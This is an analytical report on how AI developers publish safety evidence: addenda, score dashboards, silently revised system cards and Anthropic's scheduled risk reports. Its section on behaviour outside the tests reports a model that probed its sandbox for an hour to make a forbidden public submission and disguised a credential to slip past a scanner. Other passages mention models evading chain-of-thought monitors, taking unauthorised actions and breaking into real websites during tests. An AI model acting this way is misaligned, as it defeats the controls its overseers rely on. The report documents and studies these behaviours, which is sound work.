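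An addendum should compare a new model with a fixed baseline as well as with the previous version, much as Google's framework compares each new version with the last one it fully assessed. OpenAI came close to this in the GPT-5.1 addendum, which gives scores for both the August and October versions of the chat model. On mental health, GPT-5.1 Instant did worse than the October version but much better than the August version, with 88.3% acceptable answers compared with 25.1%. Readers would have missed either the decline or the improvement if the addendum had included only one of the earlier versions.

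OpenAI's scores for the same version of a model differ from one addendum to the next. When an addendum lacks such a column, a reader therefore cannot combine two documents by taking the first change from one and the second from the other.

| Test | Version tested | Score in October 2025 | Score in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 15 August | 0.507 | 0.688 |
| Extremism | 3 October | 0.925 | 0.978 |
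| Intent to self-harm | 3 October | 0.933 | 0.893 |
| StrongReject jailbreaks | 15 August | 0.926 to 0.967, by category | 0.683 |

In October, the newer version scored slightly lower than the older one on extremism, but in November OpenAI scored the same two versions at 0.978 and 0.922, a clear gain for the newer one. The jailbreak scores differ so much between the two months that the tests can have little in common beyond their name. In the November table, where OpenAI ran the same test on all the versions, the jailbreak score improved from 0.850 to 0.976 for GPT-5.1 Instant. Comparing that 0.976 with the October figures would wrongly suggest that resistance to jailbreaks had barely changed.

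OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) advises against comparing its results with scores from earlier cards, because OpenAI's policies, graders and test questions keep changing. It adds that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models than the ones first released. Readers can therefore rely only on the comparisons that OpenAI chooses to print.

Developers also have a legitimate reason for dropping tests, which is that some become saturated, meaning that recent models all score near the maximum. OpenAI retired two older tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, for this reason. A saturated test can no longer show that a new model is better, but it can still show that an update has broken something, which is the main purpose of an addendum. On another test, of whether users can override the instructions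 of the company running the service, Astra scored 99.99%. If OpenAI retires that test as well, a drop to 97% in a later version could go unnoticed. An automated test takes little effort to keep running, and a single line in the addendum would be enough to report that the score had not changed.

### GPT-6.1 Terra

By autumn 2026, OpenAI's updates covered far more subjects than they had a year earlier. The table compares two updates from each autumn. The entries for the 2026 pair are based on their section headings.

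| Subject | GPT-5 chat model, October 2025 | GPT-5.1, November 2025 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna, 7 October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra, 26 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful requests with images | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jailbreaks | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a section on attacks over several turns | Yes |
| Hallucinations | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mental health | Within the harmful-request test | The same, with data from live use | Separate tests | Separate tests |
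| Other health questions | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt injection | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Users under 18 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful tasks carried out with tools | No | No | No separate section | Yes |
| Alignment | No | No | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers two smaller models related to Astra. Its tests include whether the models obey restrictions and whether they deceive users about obstacles they run into. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers Terra, includes a honeypot test, in which OpenAI makes a tempting but forbidden shortcut available to a model struggling with a hard hacking problem.

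OpenAI used an addendum to record that GPT-6.1 Terra had reached Critical, its highest danger level, for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports the rating. Terra is a cheap model for office work such as copying invoice details into accounting software. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a general goal. In July, less than four months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had rated Terra's predecessor High, one level lower.

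OpenAI attached the Terra addendum to the card for Astra rather than the one for GPT-5.6 because Terra uses the protections built for Astra. This choice is sensible, since those protections are the core of the safety case for a Critical model and OpenAI describes them at length in the Astra card. They include filters and a system that monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools.

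Evidence about the filters should mostly carry over to another model, but evidence about the model behind them may not. OpenAI found that Astra reveals less incriminating information in its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier flagship, and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when instructed to try. A differently trained model could do this more or less often. Its resistance to jailbreaks by patient attackers who adapt to its answers could also differ. OpenAI tests these attacks separately in the Astra card, but the Terra addendum has only one section on jailbreaks and none specifically on these attacks, although OpenAI released Terra to developers and to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users.

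Terra's alignment results depend heavily on which model it is compared with. IT之家's *OpenAI 公示 GPT-6.1 Terra 安全测试*, a Chinese news report relaying a BleepingComputer article, gives figures from a simulation of 48,690 tasks. Terra received 22 flags for serious misbehaviour, 42% fewer than GPT-6 Sol and 64% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol. The percentages imply about 38 flags for GPT-6 Sol and 61 for GPT-5.6 Sol. With counts this small, Terra's advantage over GPT-6 Sol is only just larger than chance would explain, while its advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol is clearly larger.

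Terra was flagged more often than the newer Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol for milder faults such as hiding uncertainty, getting round restrictions, leaking data and destructive actions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes that model as nearly equal to Astra at a fifth of the price, so many customers will be choosing between it and the still cheaper Terra. In a programming test with several AI agents, Terra took unauthorised actions in 11 of 80 runs, while GPT-6.1 Sol's rate was 1.25%, equivalent to one run in 80. OpenAI cautions that these results come from simulations and may not match behaviour in real use.

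Help Net Security, reporting OpenAI's claims at launch, wrote that Terra is more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within the scope of its task. This is compatible with the 11 runs in 80, because the baseline is different. To its credit, the addendum lets readers see both. One of the tables that IT之家 reproduces from it compares Terra with eight other models, which is much better than comparing it only with its predecessor. However, the table has no score on one of the three measures for GPT-5.6 Terra, the model that customers are replacing.

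### Reconstructing one model's record

A reader needs at least the addendum and the Astra card to understand Terra's safety case. To compare the new Terra fully with the old one, the reader also needs the GPT-5.6 card, where OpenAI introduced the automated prompt-injection tests that it still uses. The image tests date back to a fourth document, the ChatGPT agent card.

Luna, OpenAI's fastest and cheapest line, changes more often and is harder to follow. Someone who wants its record from July to the end of October 2026 has to open five documents:

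1. the GPT-5.6 card of 9 July, which covers the first version;
2. the update of 6 August;
3. the Astra card, to which OpenAI added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September;
4. the joint update of 7 October;
5. the addendum of 29 October, which OpenAI lists as belonging to a "GPT-6 Luna System Card".

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) explains that the August versions of Sol and Luna were for ChatGPT, while people using the programming tool Codex or ChatGPT Work stayed on the July versions. Both versions had the same names, so the document distinguishes them by month. A company whose staff used ChatGPT and either of the other products needed both documents, and had to know which version each product ran.

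Readers can manage five documents in 112 days if each links to the others and the latest shows which earlier results still hold. OpenAI's index lists the newest documents by title only and does not sort them by model. A page for each model that listed its versions in order, with the document for each, would save readers most of the work of matching documents to versions.

### Updates without a document

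The strongest argument for addenda is that, without them, the public can miss safety problems in models it already uses. OpenAI's mental health test did not exist when the company released the 15 August 2025 version of GPT-5's chat model, so it ran the test on that version retrospectively for the October addendum. Only then could the public learn that the model it had been using for seven weeks gave unacceptable answers in nearly three-quarters of the hardest mental health cases. If OpenAI had announced the October update in a release note alone, it would probably not have disclosed this result.

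Requiring a full card for every update would not have helped much. OpenAI would have had to hold back a version that was plainly safer for people in crisis while it repeated expert tests in biology, or else call the change too small to document. Developers do sometimes release a version that no card covers. GPT-5.4 Pro, a more powerful setting of GPT-5.4, went on sale this way, although the Thinking version had a card. A three-page addendum on how the extra computation affected its biology and hacking scores would have supplied the missing documentation.

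## Dashboards and cards that change after publication

An addendum updates a card as of a single date. In May 2025 OpenAI launched a single web page of test scores that it planned to keep current. It has also rewritten parts of system cards after publishing them. Under the G7 code, developers should keep their reports up to date. Both practices could meet that request if readers can still find out what a page contained before each change.

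### The Safety Evaluations Hub

OpenAI put its *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) online on 14 May 2025 and used it to publish safety scores for GPT-4.1, a model it had released without a card. In *OpenAI pledges to publish AI safety test results more often*, Wiggers (2025) noted that critics had accused OpenAI of rushing safety tests and failing to publish reports. He reported that OpenAI intended to update the hub with "major model updates". On the page itself, OpenAI promised only to update it periodically.

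The hub had four groups of tests. In the first, on disallowed content, OpenAI gave the model requests that company policy forbids it to fulfil, and an automated grader checked each answer. The "not_unsafe" score was the share of answers in which the grader found nothing unsafe. A model could get a perfect 1.0 by refusing every request, so OpenAI paired this score with "not_overrefuse", the share of harmless requests that the model fulfilled.

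These scores depend on the grader. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives the model a score of 0.868 on hateful content, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow. It left the score in the table and explained it in a footnote. On a dashboard without footnotes, the model would have looked worse than GPT-5.4.

The second group tests jailbreaks, using StrongReject and prompts from human red-teamers. For StrongReject, OpenAI uses a measure called goodness@0.1, which counts only the most effective tenth of the jailbreak techniques for each prompt. If three of 30 techniques work on every prompt and the other 27 never work, the model answers safely 90% of the time, but its goodness@0.1 is zero. This measure is a sensible way to score a defence, because an attacker can keep trying until something works. It also helps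 explain why GPT-4.1 did so much worse on StrongReject than on the human-written jailbreaks.

The third group measures hallucinations with SimpleQA and PersonQA. OpenAI ran both without web access and expected browsing to improve some of the results. The fourth covers the "instruction hierarchy", which ranks system messages above messages from an app's developer, and those above messages from the user. The model passes if it follows the highest-ranking message when they conflict. In one test, it must act as a mathematics tutor who never gives away the answer, while the user tries to trick it into doing so.

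### What the hub left out

OpenAI described the hub's contents as a "subset" of its safety tests and a "snapshot", and referred readers to its system cards and Preparedness Framework assessments for the rest. The largest omission was test results on dangerous capabilities. Most models' system cards included them, but GPT-4.1 had no system card. Of the items on the White House list, the hub covered some adversarial tests and some limits on performance, but it had no group for bias and no results on weapons or cyberattacks.

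OpenAI's hub also covered only text, so it left out images and tasks that models carry out with tools. None of its four groups of evaluations measured sycophancy, although OpenAI opened the hub less than three weeks after releasing the GPT-4o update that flattered users.

Developers that choose their own safety tests can favour those on which their models do well, even unintentionally. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024), which proposes a standard set of tests, argues that developers report results on a narrow and idiosyncratic selection of benchmarks. It cites a review that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used on leading models by March 2024. Outsiders can check a score on a public benchmark such as StrongReject, but they cannot repeat a test built from OpenAI's own red-teaming unless the company shares the prompts.

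The nearest equivalents from other developers are Anthropic's Transparency Hub, which summarises its system cards, and Google DeepMind's index of model cards. Both are better for looking up a single model than for tracking a score across models.

### From the hub to the deployment safety site

OpenAI updated the hub at least once between May 2025 and February 2026. *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, an undated tutorial that was online by February 2026, describes two tests that the hub lacked in May 2025, a variant of SimpleQA and the Production Benchmarks. The latter is a harder set of disallowed requests that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. The tutorial doesn't cover the models, so it does not show which ones OpenAI added or when. The hub itself carried only the date of its last update.

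OpenAI has since focused on the deployment safety site. By September 2026, its general safety page directed readers there, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' online documents. OpenAI does not appear to have announced that the site replaces the hub, and it is unclear whether anyone still maintains the hub.

The site is a collection of documents. Each card is a web page with numbered sections that other pages can link to directly, and many are also available as PDFs. The cards are much more substantive than the hub because they cover dangerous capabilities, safeguards and tests by outsiders. However, the site lacks the hub's main feature, a place to compare many models on the same test. Anyone who wants the history of one score has to collect it from separate cards, and the test has often changed between them.

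### Tests that wear out

Less than a year after the hub opened, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 used different tests in three of the hub's four groups and had no section for the fourth.

| Group | Hub, May 2025 | GPT-5.5 card, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disallowed content | A standard set and a harder "challenge" set | Production Benchmarks |
| Jailbreaks | StrongReject and prompts from human red-teamers | Attackers who adapt over a whole conversation |
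| Hallucinations | SimpleQA and PersonQA | Conversations in which users had reported factual errors |
| Instruction hierarchy | Conflicting messages | No section |

OpenAI had a good reason for at least the first change. In the GPT-5.2 card, it said it had introduced the Production Benchmarks because the standard tests had become "relatively saturated". But replacing a test breaks the series of comparable results, and the new test may keep changing for a while. OpenAI replaced StrongReject shortly before it released GPT-5.4 in March 2026. In May, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reported a decline on the new jailbreak test but called the results "directional rather than definitive", because the company was still changing the test. OpenAI repeated the phrase in August.

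In one case, OpenAI dropped a test just after a model had done worse on it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes a test of prompt injection through function calls, the requests a model sends to other software. GPT-5.1 Thinking had scored 1.000, GPT-5.2 Thinking 0.996 and GPT-5.4 Thinking 0.978, and OpenAI acknowledged a slight regression. Seven weeks later, the prompt-injection section of the GPT-5.5 card omitted the test without giving a reason, and readers could not learn from that card whether the decline had continued. In August, OpenAI reported on a version of the test with stronger attacks.

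The GPT-5.5 Instant card compares four generations of OpenAI's fast chat model on the same tests, which can reveal more than a shorter series.

| Share of acceptable answers, Instant models | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.845 | 0.810 |
| Other disallowed sexual content | 0.932 | 0.940 | 0.857 | 0.806 |

OpenAI marks significant changes with an asterisk, using McNemar's test, which considers only the prompts on which exactly one of the two models failed. This is an improvement on the GPT-5.5 card of late April, where OpenAI wrote that "most" regressions were not significant without saying which ones were. But OpenAI tests only the latest step. In the first row, the latest fall, from 0.845 to 0.810, is not significant, so OpenAI calls the two models comparable in that category. Over all three steps, the share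 of unacceptable answers rose from 7.6% to 19%.

These are deliberately hard cases, and OpenAI ran them without the filters that protect ChatGPT users, so the figures do not show how often real users see such answers. Without the number of prompts, outsiders also cannot test whether the whole decline is statistically significant. Still, developers tend to miss this kind of gradual loss when they compare each version only with the previous one, and OpenAI does not discuss the decline.

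### Old models with new scores

OpenAI often retests older models in both its full cards and its addenda, and it warns that the new figures "may vary slightly" from the ones at launch. Retesting is sound in principle, because a comparison is fair only if it uses the same test for every model. But some of the figures change by much more than a slight amount. The table compares Production Benchmarks scores in the GPT-5.4 card of 5 March 2026 with those in the GPT-5.5 card of 23 April.

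| Category | GPT-5.1 Thinking, March | GPT-5.1 Thinking, April | GPT-5.2 Thinking, March | GPT-5.2 Thinking, April | GPT-5.4 Thinking, both cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.837 | 0.990 | 0.923 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Hate | 0.841 | 0.808 | 0.979 | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Violence | 0.855 | 0.800 | 0.909 | 0.877 | 0.831 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.913 | 0.916 | 0.991 | 0.948 | 0.966 |

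In its March card, OpenAI highlighted a statistically significant improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 on non-violent wrongdoing, a gain of 7.7 percentage points. In the April card, the gain was 0.7 points because GPT-5.2's score had risen. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2 on hate and on sexual content involving minors in the March card, but better on both in the April card. Across all nine categories, GPT-5.4 trailed GPT-5.2 in six in March and four in April.

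OpenAI may have changed the older models, the test questions or the grader, and its general warning does not distinguish between them. If it improved GPT-5.1 after launch, users of that model had a safer product than the March card suggested. If it changed the test, part of the improvement it reported for GPT-5.4 may not be real.

All nine of GPT-5.4's scores are identical to three decimals in both cards. A new run would almost certainly have changed some of them, so OpenAI probably reused the March results. If so, the April table puts new measurements of the older models next to old measurements of GPT-5.4, which undermines the reason for measuring again.

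Scores on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic conversations about health, changed even more. GPT-5.4's score fell from 62.6% in March to 55.7% in April, and its score on the hardest questions fell from 40.1% to 30.3%. OpenAI disclosed that it had updated its implementation of the test. But GPT-5.4's average answer also shrank by about a third, from 3,311 to 2,275 characters, while GPT-5.2's answers stayed about the same length. A change in grading alone cannot shorten answers, so the model, its settings or the prompts must have changed too. GPT-5.2 led GPT-5.4 by five points on the main test in April, after the two had been less than a point apart in March.

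OpenAI handled another change to HealthBench well. Long answers tend to score higher, so in April it began to subtract a penalty for length. For an answer of L characters on the main test, the adjusted score is

raw score − 2.99 × (L − 2,000) / 500.

GPT-5.1 had the highest raw score of the five models in the table, 64.2, with an average length of 4,222 characters. Its penalty is 2.99 × 2,222 / 500, or about 13.3 points. That leaves it with the lowest adjusted score, 50.9. OpenAI published the formula, the raw scores and the lengths, so readers can undo the adjustment if they disagree with it.

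### Behaviour outside the tests

Even a stable set of tests cannot reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. About two months before the post, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. When some OpenAI staff began to use the model under monitoring, it did things that the existing pre-release tests had not caught.

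In one case, the model was trying to beat a public record for training a small language model in the fewest steps. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The contest rules called for a public submission on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. Its sandbox should have prevented this, but the model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and made the submission. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

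In another case, a scanner stopped the model from using an access credential. The model split the credential into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while its program was running. It told the user, and wrote in its chain of thought, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

The hub's tests of conflicting instructions come closest to the first case, but they measure which instruction a model follows, not how far it will go to carry it out. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and prompted them as a user with a question would.

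OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to retain its instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It gives no figures, and it warns that a replay does not always reproduce the original behaviour.

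A full system card would probably have missed these problems too, since OpenAI would have based it on the same tests. But a developer can add a new test to a web page as soon as an incident shows the need for one, and can run it on models already in use. In July OpenAI described its new tests but did not publish scores from them.

### Cards edited in place

OpenAI revised the GPT-5.5 card on 24 April 2026, the day after publishing it. A notice in the introduction gives the date and states that the company added information about safeguards for API customers, but OpenAI did not mark the new text. A comparison of the two versions shows three added paragraphs in the section on action against individual accounts.

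The notice's first paragraph describes a field in which a business can identify its end users to OpenAI, so that OpenAI can act against one abuser without cutting off everyone else. In the second, OpenAI discloses that it may keep material from some customers, such as those who do a lot of cybersecurity work, if its filters flag the material as a severe cyber risk. The third explains that nothing changes for most customers. A company that sends confidential code through the API would want to know that OpenAI might keep it, but the notice gives the company little reason to look for that information.

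As of 31 May, OpenAI had left another part of the card, on safeguard testing, unchanged. Before the release, the UK's AI Security Institute had spent six hours developing a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then strengthened its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. The card did not state whether a second test had taken place.

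Also on 24 April, OpenAI made a more serious change to the seven-week-old GPT-5.4 card. It revised its findings on monitorability, which is how well a second model can tell what a model is doing from its chain of thought. The table shows how the findings changed, with GPT-5 Thinking as the baseline.

| Group of tests | Card of 5 March | Card as revised on 24 April |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned behaviour in tasks with tools | A substantial improvement, to nearly 100% | A substantial decline |
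| Impossible tasks | A decline | An improvement |
| Use of remembered information | A decline | A substantial decline |

OpenAI noted the date at the top of the section, but did not record the earlier findings or explain why they had changed. The most likely reason is a new method for filtering out noisy results, which appears in the revised text but not in the original. OpenAI had used the same method in the GPT-5.5 card a day earlier, and presumably recalculated the older results to match.

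The revised section is in some ways more informative than the first. OpenAI traced the decline on misaligned behaviour to a single test, reviewed examples by hand, and concluded that the monitor and the grader often checked for different things. It therefore planned to leave that test and the memory test out of future cards until it had repaired them. This is reasonable, and OpenAI explains it in both cards. But existing citations of the March card for the nearly 100% figure now point to a page that reports the opposite.

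### Developers' change logs

Of the three largest developers, Anthropic keeps the most useful record of changes, a dated list of edits in its Claude Opus 4.5 card. OpenAI dates its updates, either for the whole card or for one section, and sometimes says what they concern. Google's index shows only the date of the last update, and Google left no note when it deleted a promise from the Gemini 2.5 Pro card.

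The PDF and web versions of an OpenAI card can also differ. The GPT-5.5 Instant card is dated 4 May 2026 in the PDF and 5 May on the web page. That difference is harmless, but a reader who saved the first PDF of the GPT-5.5 card has a version without the three paragraphs on API customers. OpenAI was clearer about GPT-5.6. It announced in the preview card that it would publish an updated version for general availability, and the new card appeared on 9 July.

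Outsiders can fill some of the gaps by saving copies. ConductAtlas' *Document monitoring timeline* (2026) recorded eleven changes to OpenAI's landing page for the GPT-5.5 card between 6 July and 20 August 2026, all to formatting or links to other articles. The timeline begins more than two months after the April revision and covers only the landing page, not the full card it links to. A tracker like this can show that a text has changed, but it can't explain why a score changed, which only the developer knows.

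A good log would need one short entry for each change. The table shows what the entry would contain for the largest change in GPT-5.1 Thinking's scores, and how much of that information OpenAI has published.

| Item | Entry for GPT-5.1 Thinking | What OpenAI has published |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Non-violent wrongdoing, Production Benchmarks | The name and a general description |
| Old score and date | 0.837, 5 March 2026 | In the GPT-5.4 card only |
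| New score and date | 0.990, 23 April 2026 | In the GPT-5.5 card only |
| Versions of the model | Unknown | "Latest versions", without dates |
| Versions of the questions and the grader | Unknown | Nothing |
| Reason for the change | Unknown | A general warning that scores vary |

OpenAI presumably has the missing details in its own records, so publishing them should take little work. Replacing a test takes slightly more work, since the developer should run both the old and new tests on at least two models so that readers can judge how the scores relate. The developer should also keep each earlier version of a card online at its own address, because a citation is of little use if the cited text has changed.

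## Risk reports issued on a schedule

Risk reports are issued on a schedule, whereas cards, addenda and dashboards are organized by model. Each report covers the risks of a developer's models as a whole at that time, including models that only the developer's own staff can use. Google promised something similar in 2025 but later deleted the promise. Anthropic wrote a schedule into its safety framework in February 2026 and published two reports within six months.

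### From tests per model to reports per period

In 2024, Anthropic extended its testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late and argues that the delay made the tests better.

The risk reports grew out of research on sabotage. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), written as practice for later obligations, assessed the risk that models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025 might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It rated that risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report in October with an internal review and an independent one by METR. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a similar report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable,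 and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. Two weeks later, it announced version 3.0 of its policy, which put the main risk analysis on a schedule.

### What a report must contain

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report has a coverage date, at most 30 days before publication, and covers every model publicly available on that date. It also covers models in internal use if Anthropic has determined that they could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in an earlier report. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically meets this condition.

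Every report must cover at least three threats. They are chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings (for example, a model that sabotages safety research inside an AI company), and automated R&D, in which AI speeds up research so much that dangerous technology arrives very quickly. Anthropic has to publish

- its tests of each model's capabilities and behaviour, with the results;
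- the protections in place on the coverage date, and how well they work;
- the risk that remains, for each threat and overall;
- its reasons for thinking that the benefits justify this risk;
- notable changes and lapses in its protections since the previous report;
- a review of its decisions to start using powerful models internally between reports.

Developers have to report more about lapses and past decisions in a risk report than in a system card, because the model has hardly been in use when a card is written at launch. The policy does not require results on bias, hallucinations or ordinary refusals, however, so a risk report can cover less than a system card on these topics and would, on its own, leave out much of the White House list.

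Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report. If a report relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create much of the danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. The Trust helps oversee Anthropic and has no financial stake in it. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted text. Anthropic must disclose each redaction in the public version and aims to give a brief reason.

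The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model past the automated R&D threshold and the public version omits so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions. A model passes that threshold if Anthropic finds that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that automation has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. In the policy's example of doubling, more computation and better algorithms each bring a threefold gain in a normal year, so effective compute grows by a factor of 9. At double the pace, it would grow by a factor of 81 (9 × 9) in a year. Outside review would be useful long before a model reaches this threshold. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request a review at any time.

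### What Anthropic owes between reports

The policy states that risk reports will not accompany each launch, and it does not require a system card for each launch either. Between reports, Anthropic has to publish an analysis of a single model only if

1. it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public; or
2. it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than all those models, in which case it has 30 days to publish.

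Anthropic published one such analysis, the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April, about six weeks after the first risk report. It covers how Anthropic monitored the model's training and whether the model could keep secrets or reason in ways that overseers cannot see. For less capable models, the company has relied on system cards. In the card for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, Anthropic reports tests on all three threats and concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model.

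Under this rule, a series of small gains might never trigger a fresh analysis. Anthropic does not define "significantly", and it counts system cards among its earlier public analyses, so each new card can raise the baseline for the next model. Google's framework uses a fixed baseline to prevent this. Anthropic's schedule limits the problem, because any model that stays on sale should appear in a report within about seven months. That allows six months between reports and up to 30 days between coverage and publication.

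### The February and August reports

| | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Late February 2026 | 14 August 2026 |
| Length | More than 100 pages | 186 pages |
| Most capable model covered | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Model 2", for internal use only |
| Misalignment risk | Very low | Low |
| Outside review | METR, of the section on automated R&D | None requested by the Trust |

The second report came out a week or two before the six-month limit. Its coverage date was 15 July, exactly 30 days before publication, which is the maximum gap allowed. Anthropic had introduced coverage dates only in July, to make long reports easier to finish without adding last-minute developments.

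METR (2026), which had access to additional non-public material, published its findings on the February report on 8 May, more than two months after the report appeared. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. It kept this conclusion in an updated review that took account of changes Anthropic was expected to make. The conclusion is about the quality of the argument and does not imply that the risk was high. Still, a more careful argument is supposed to be the main advantage of a periodic report, and the only section METR reviewed fell short.

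In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The incidents took place during tests in which models had internet access that Anthropic had not intended. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz reports 141,006 such test runs and three incidents in which models broke into real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a large retrospective review, which it began after similar events at OpenAI.

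The new rating shows that Anthropic considers the risk greater than it did in February, but not how much greater. Mowshowitz does not think the ratings have strict definitions, and he leans towards "medium" himself.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic rates the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence than before. Claude now writes a large majority of the code Anthropic adds to its products. The company believes AI has made its research significantly faster, though less than twice as fast.

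The most serious disclosure may be about biological weapons. Since May 2025, Anthropic has protected its strongest models with filters that block help with such weapons. Until April 2026, the filters did not run on about 133 million conversations that its contractors had with the models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz points out that, in its section on these weapons, Anthropic also retroactively raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low". The filters were still off for contractors when the February report came out, so that report had rated the risk too favourably. The second report corrected the rating publicly, which a developer would have had little occasion to do in the launch card for another model.

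### Six launches in 111 days

Anthropic had six launches in 111 days, from Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 to Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, about 22 days apart on average. It published one risk report in the same period. The table shows which launches fell within the report's scope and what Anthropic told readers in its system cards in the meantime.

| Launch | Date | Within the August report's scope? | What the system cards said about the risks |
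|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Yes, 66 days after launch | Tests of Mythos 5 on weapons, AI research and alignment |
| Sonnet 5 | 30 June | Yes, 45 days after launch | Not more capable overall than earlier models |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | No, launched nine days after the coverage date | Not more capable overall than earlier models |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No | Mythos 5.1 is Anthropic's most capable model |
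| Opus 5.5 | Late September | No | Higher thresholds for weapons and autonomy not reached |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | No | Higher thresholds not reached, because Opus 5.5 had not reached them |

Customers choosing one of these models on launch day had no risk report that covered it. Until 14 August, the newest report was the one from February, and the strongest model it covered was Opus 4.6. The August report did not cover Opus 5, which had already launched. Under the policy, the third report is due between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027, so Opus 5 would first appear in a risk report 113 to 205 days after its launch. By then, many customers will have moved to Opus 5.5.

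The policy covers models that the public can use on the coverage date, so a model that Anthropic launched and withdrew between two coverage dates would not have to appear in either report. This matters little while developers keep old models available for a year or more, but that would change if they began retiring models as quickly as they replace them.

System cards provided most of the safety documentation in these months, including cards for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 that the policy did not require. The policy may have required a new analysis when Mythos 5.1 launched, because Anthropic called it its most capable model. That depends on whether the gain over Mythos 5 and the other models Anthropic had analysed was "significant", which Anthropic judges itself.

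### The case for a schedule

The best argument for reporting on a schedule is that a model can cause harm before its release, or without ever being released. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic describes Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and will use it only internally. On a test in which models look for the causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, Model 2 scored 62.8%, Mythos Preview 54.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate that a model could replace its research staff. If the company published safety information only at launches, outsiders would have no document on Model 2, which scored the highest of the three.

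Anthropic also described how it had approved Model 2 for internal use. It first deployed the model on a limited basis, in places with better controls. The review was much shorter than one for a public release, consisted mostly of discussions among key staff, and relied largely on evidence from earlier versions of the model. Outsiders know about these weaknesses because the policy requires Anthropic to account for such decisions.

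A later report can also include what a developer learned after launch. Fable 5 came with defences against distillation by rivals, who could train their own models on its outputs. One defence uses a smaller model to paraphrase the visible reasoning that Fable 5 writes between tool calls. rud.is (2026), a blog that examined the August report, notes that a bug weakened this defence on one of Anthropic's services for a few days after launch.

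Some supporters of schedules also argue that release deadlines produce worse tests. During the 2025 dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, one participant in an online discussion suggested that Google could have promised to evaluate its most powerful model at least every four months, instead of running one round of tests for each model. The discussion also included an argument for allowing a month after release, on the grounds that a launch-day deadline would rush tests and force safety staff to neglect more important work.

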